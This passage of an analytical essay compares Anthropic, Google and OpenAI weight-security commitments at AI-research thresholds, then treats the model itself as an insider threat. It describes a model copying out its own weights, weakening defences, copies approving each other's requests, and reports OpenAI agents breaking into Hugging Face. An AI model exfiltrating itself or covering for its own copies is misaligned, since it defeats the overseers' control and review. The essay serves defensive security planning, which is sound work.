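| Anthropic | A model can replace all its researchers at up to about five times their cost, or progress has doubled | Anthropic's own plans for security research and central monitoring. SL4 is a recommendation to the industry, and Anthropic promises to delay only under certain conditions |
| Google | A model has substantially accelerated AI progress | SL3, or other security that Google judges adequate |
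| Google | A model can fully automate the work of any of its AI research teams | SL4, with the same alternative |
| OpenAI | High: a model helps each researcher as much as a mid-career research engineer would | The security practices in Appendix C.3 |
| OpenAI | Critical: a model can fully automate AI research | A halt to further development until OpenAI has specified controls that meet a Critical standard |

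So none of these declarations would automatically make the weights secure against state attackers. OpenAI's Critical rule is the strictest as written, but OpenAI could let some work continue, as it did with Astra.

The declaration might also come late, because a company can only tell that a doubling is sustained after it has lasted a while, and a thief could take the weights in the meantime. The same applies to Google, which may use its own record of accelerating research to judge how close it is.

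A model could also plausibly become very valuable without anyone making the declaration. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three scenarios from Anthropic: progress stalls, AI makes companies far more productive while people keep control of the direction, or AI improves itself without them. Anthropic sees itself in the second scenario, where a company of 100 people might do the work of 10,000 or more. A rival government would badly want a model that made this possible, but the model might never trigger Anthropic's recommendation of SL4.

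### When the model is the insider

The thief could also be an AI model, which might copy its own weights out, help someone else take them, or weaken the defences around them. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which shows that a developer's own models can attack a real organisation.

Anthropic's 2023 promise of "containment" covered escape by the model itself, but its later lists of attackers did not include the model. In February 2026, Anthropic returned to the idea by setting a goal of detecting worrying behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)". OpenAI's approach to Critical models must likewise withstand both misaligned models and malicious people.

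Google says that security also protects against a model "exfiltrating itself". But it still uses RAND's levels for models that accelerate or automate AI research, because it knows of no more useful reference, and admits in a footnote that RAND's framework "is not specifically designed to address this case". That is reasonable for now, but a company at SL3 or SL4 has met a goal about human attackers, and nobody has defined what protection the same level should provide against an AI attacker.

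Many of the usual measures against insiders, such as background checks and reviews of personal finances, don't work on AI models. Other measures work just as well on a model as on a person, including isolated networks, limits on outbound data, and monitoring by staff who can respond at any hour. A developer can also test a model thousands of times in staged situations, monitor its reasoning, and shut it down, none of which it can do with an employee.

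The bigger difference is that a company runs many copies of the same model, and a second copy is a poor substitute for a second person when a request needs approval. Suppose each employee with access has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. If two randomly chosen employees must approve each request, the chance that both are willing is 0.01%. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model is willing to steal the weights, in which case every copy is. If one copy makes the request and another approves it, the chance that both are willing is still 1%. This is an extreme case, because real copies with different instructions may behave differently.

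That substitution will be tempting because human review is already slowing Anthropic down. Anthropic used Claude to help review routine code changes in 2025, and by mid-2026 Claude was writing most of the company's code. Anthropic's plan to have AI search its development records for suspicious behaviour raises the same concern. If Claude searches the records, it will be looking for misconduct by copies of itself, so a different model or a human should check at least some of them too.

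Google's most relevant threshold is its tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. Once a model reaches that level, Google periodically reassesses the danger, including the danger from using the model inside the company. If it finds the danger unacceptable, it adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. It can also accept the remaining risk if it judges the model "very unlikely" to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous.
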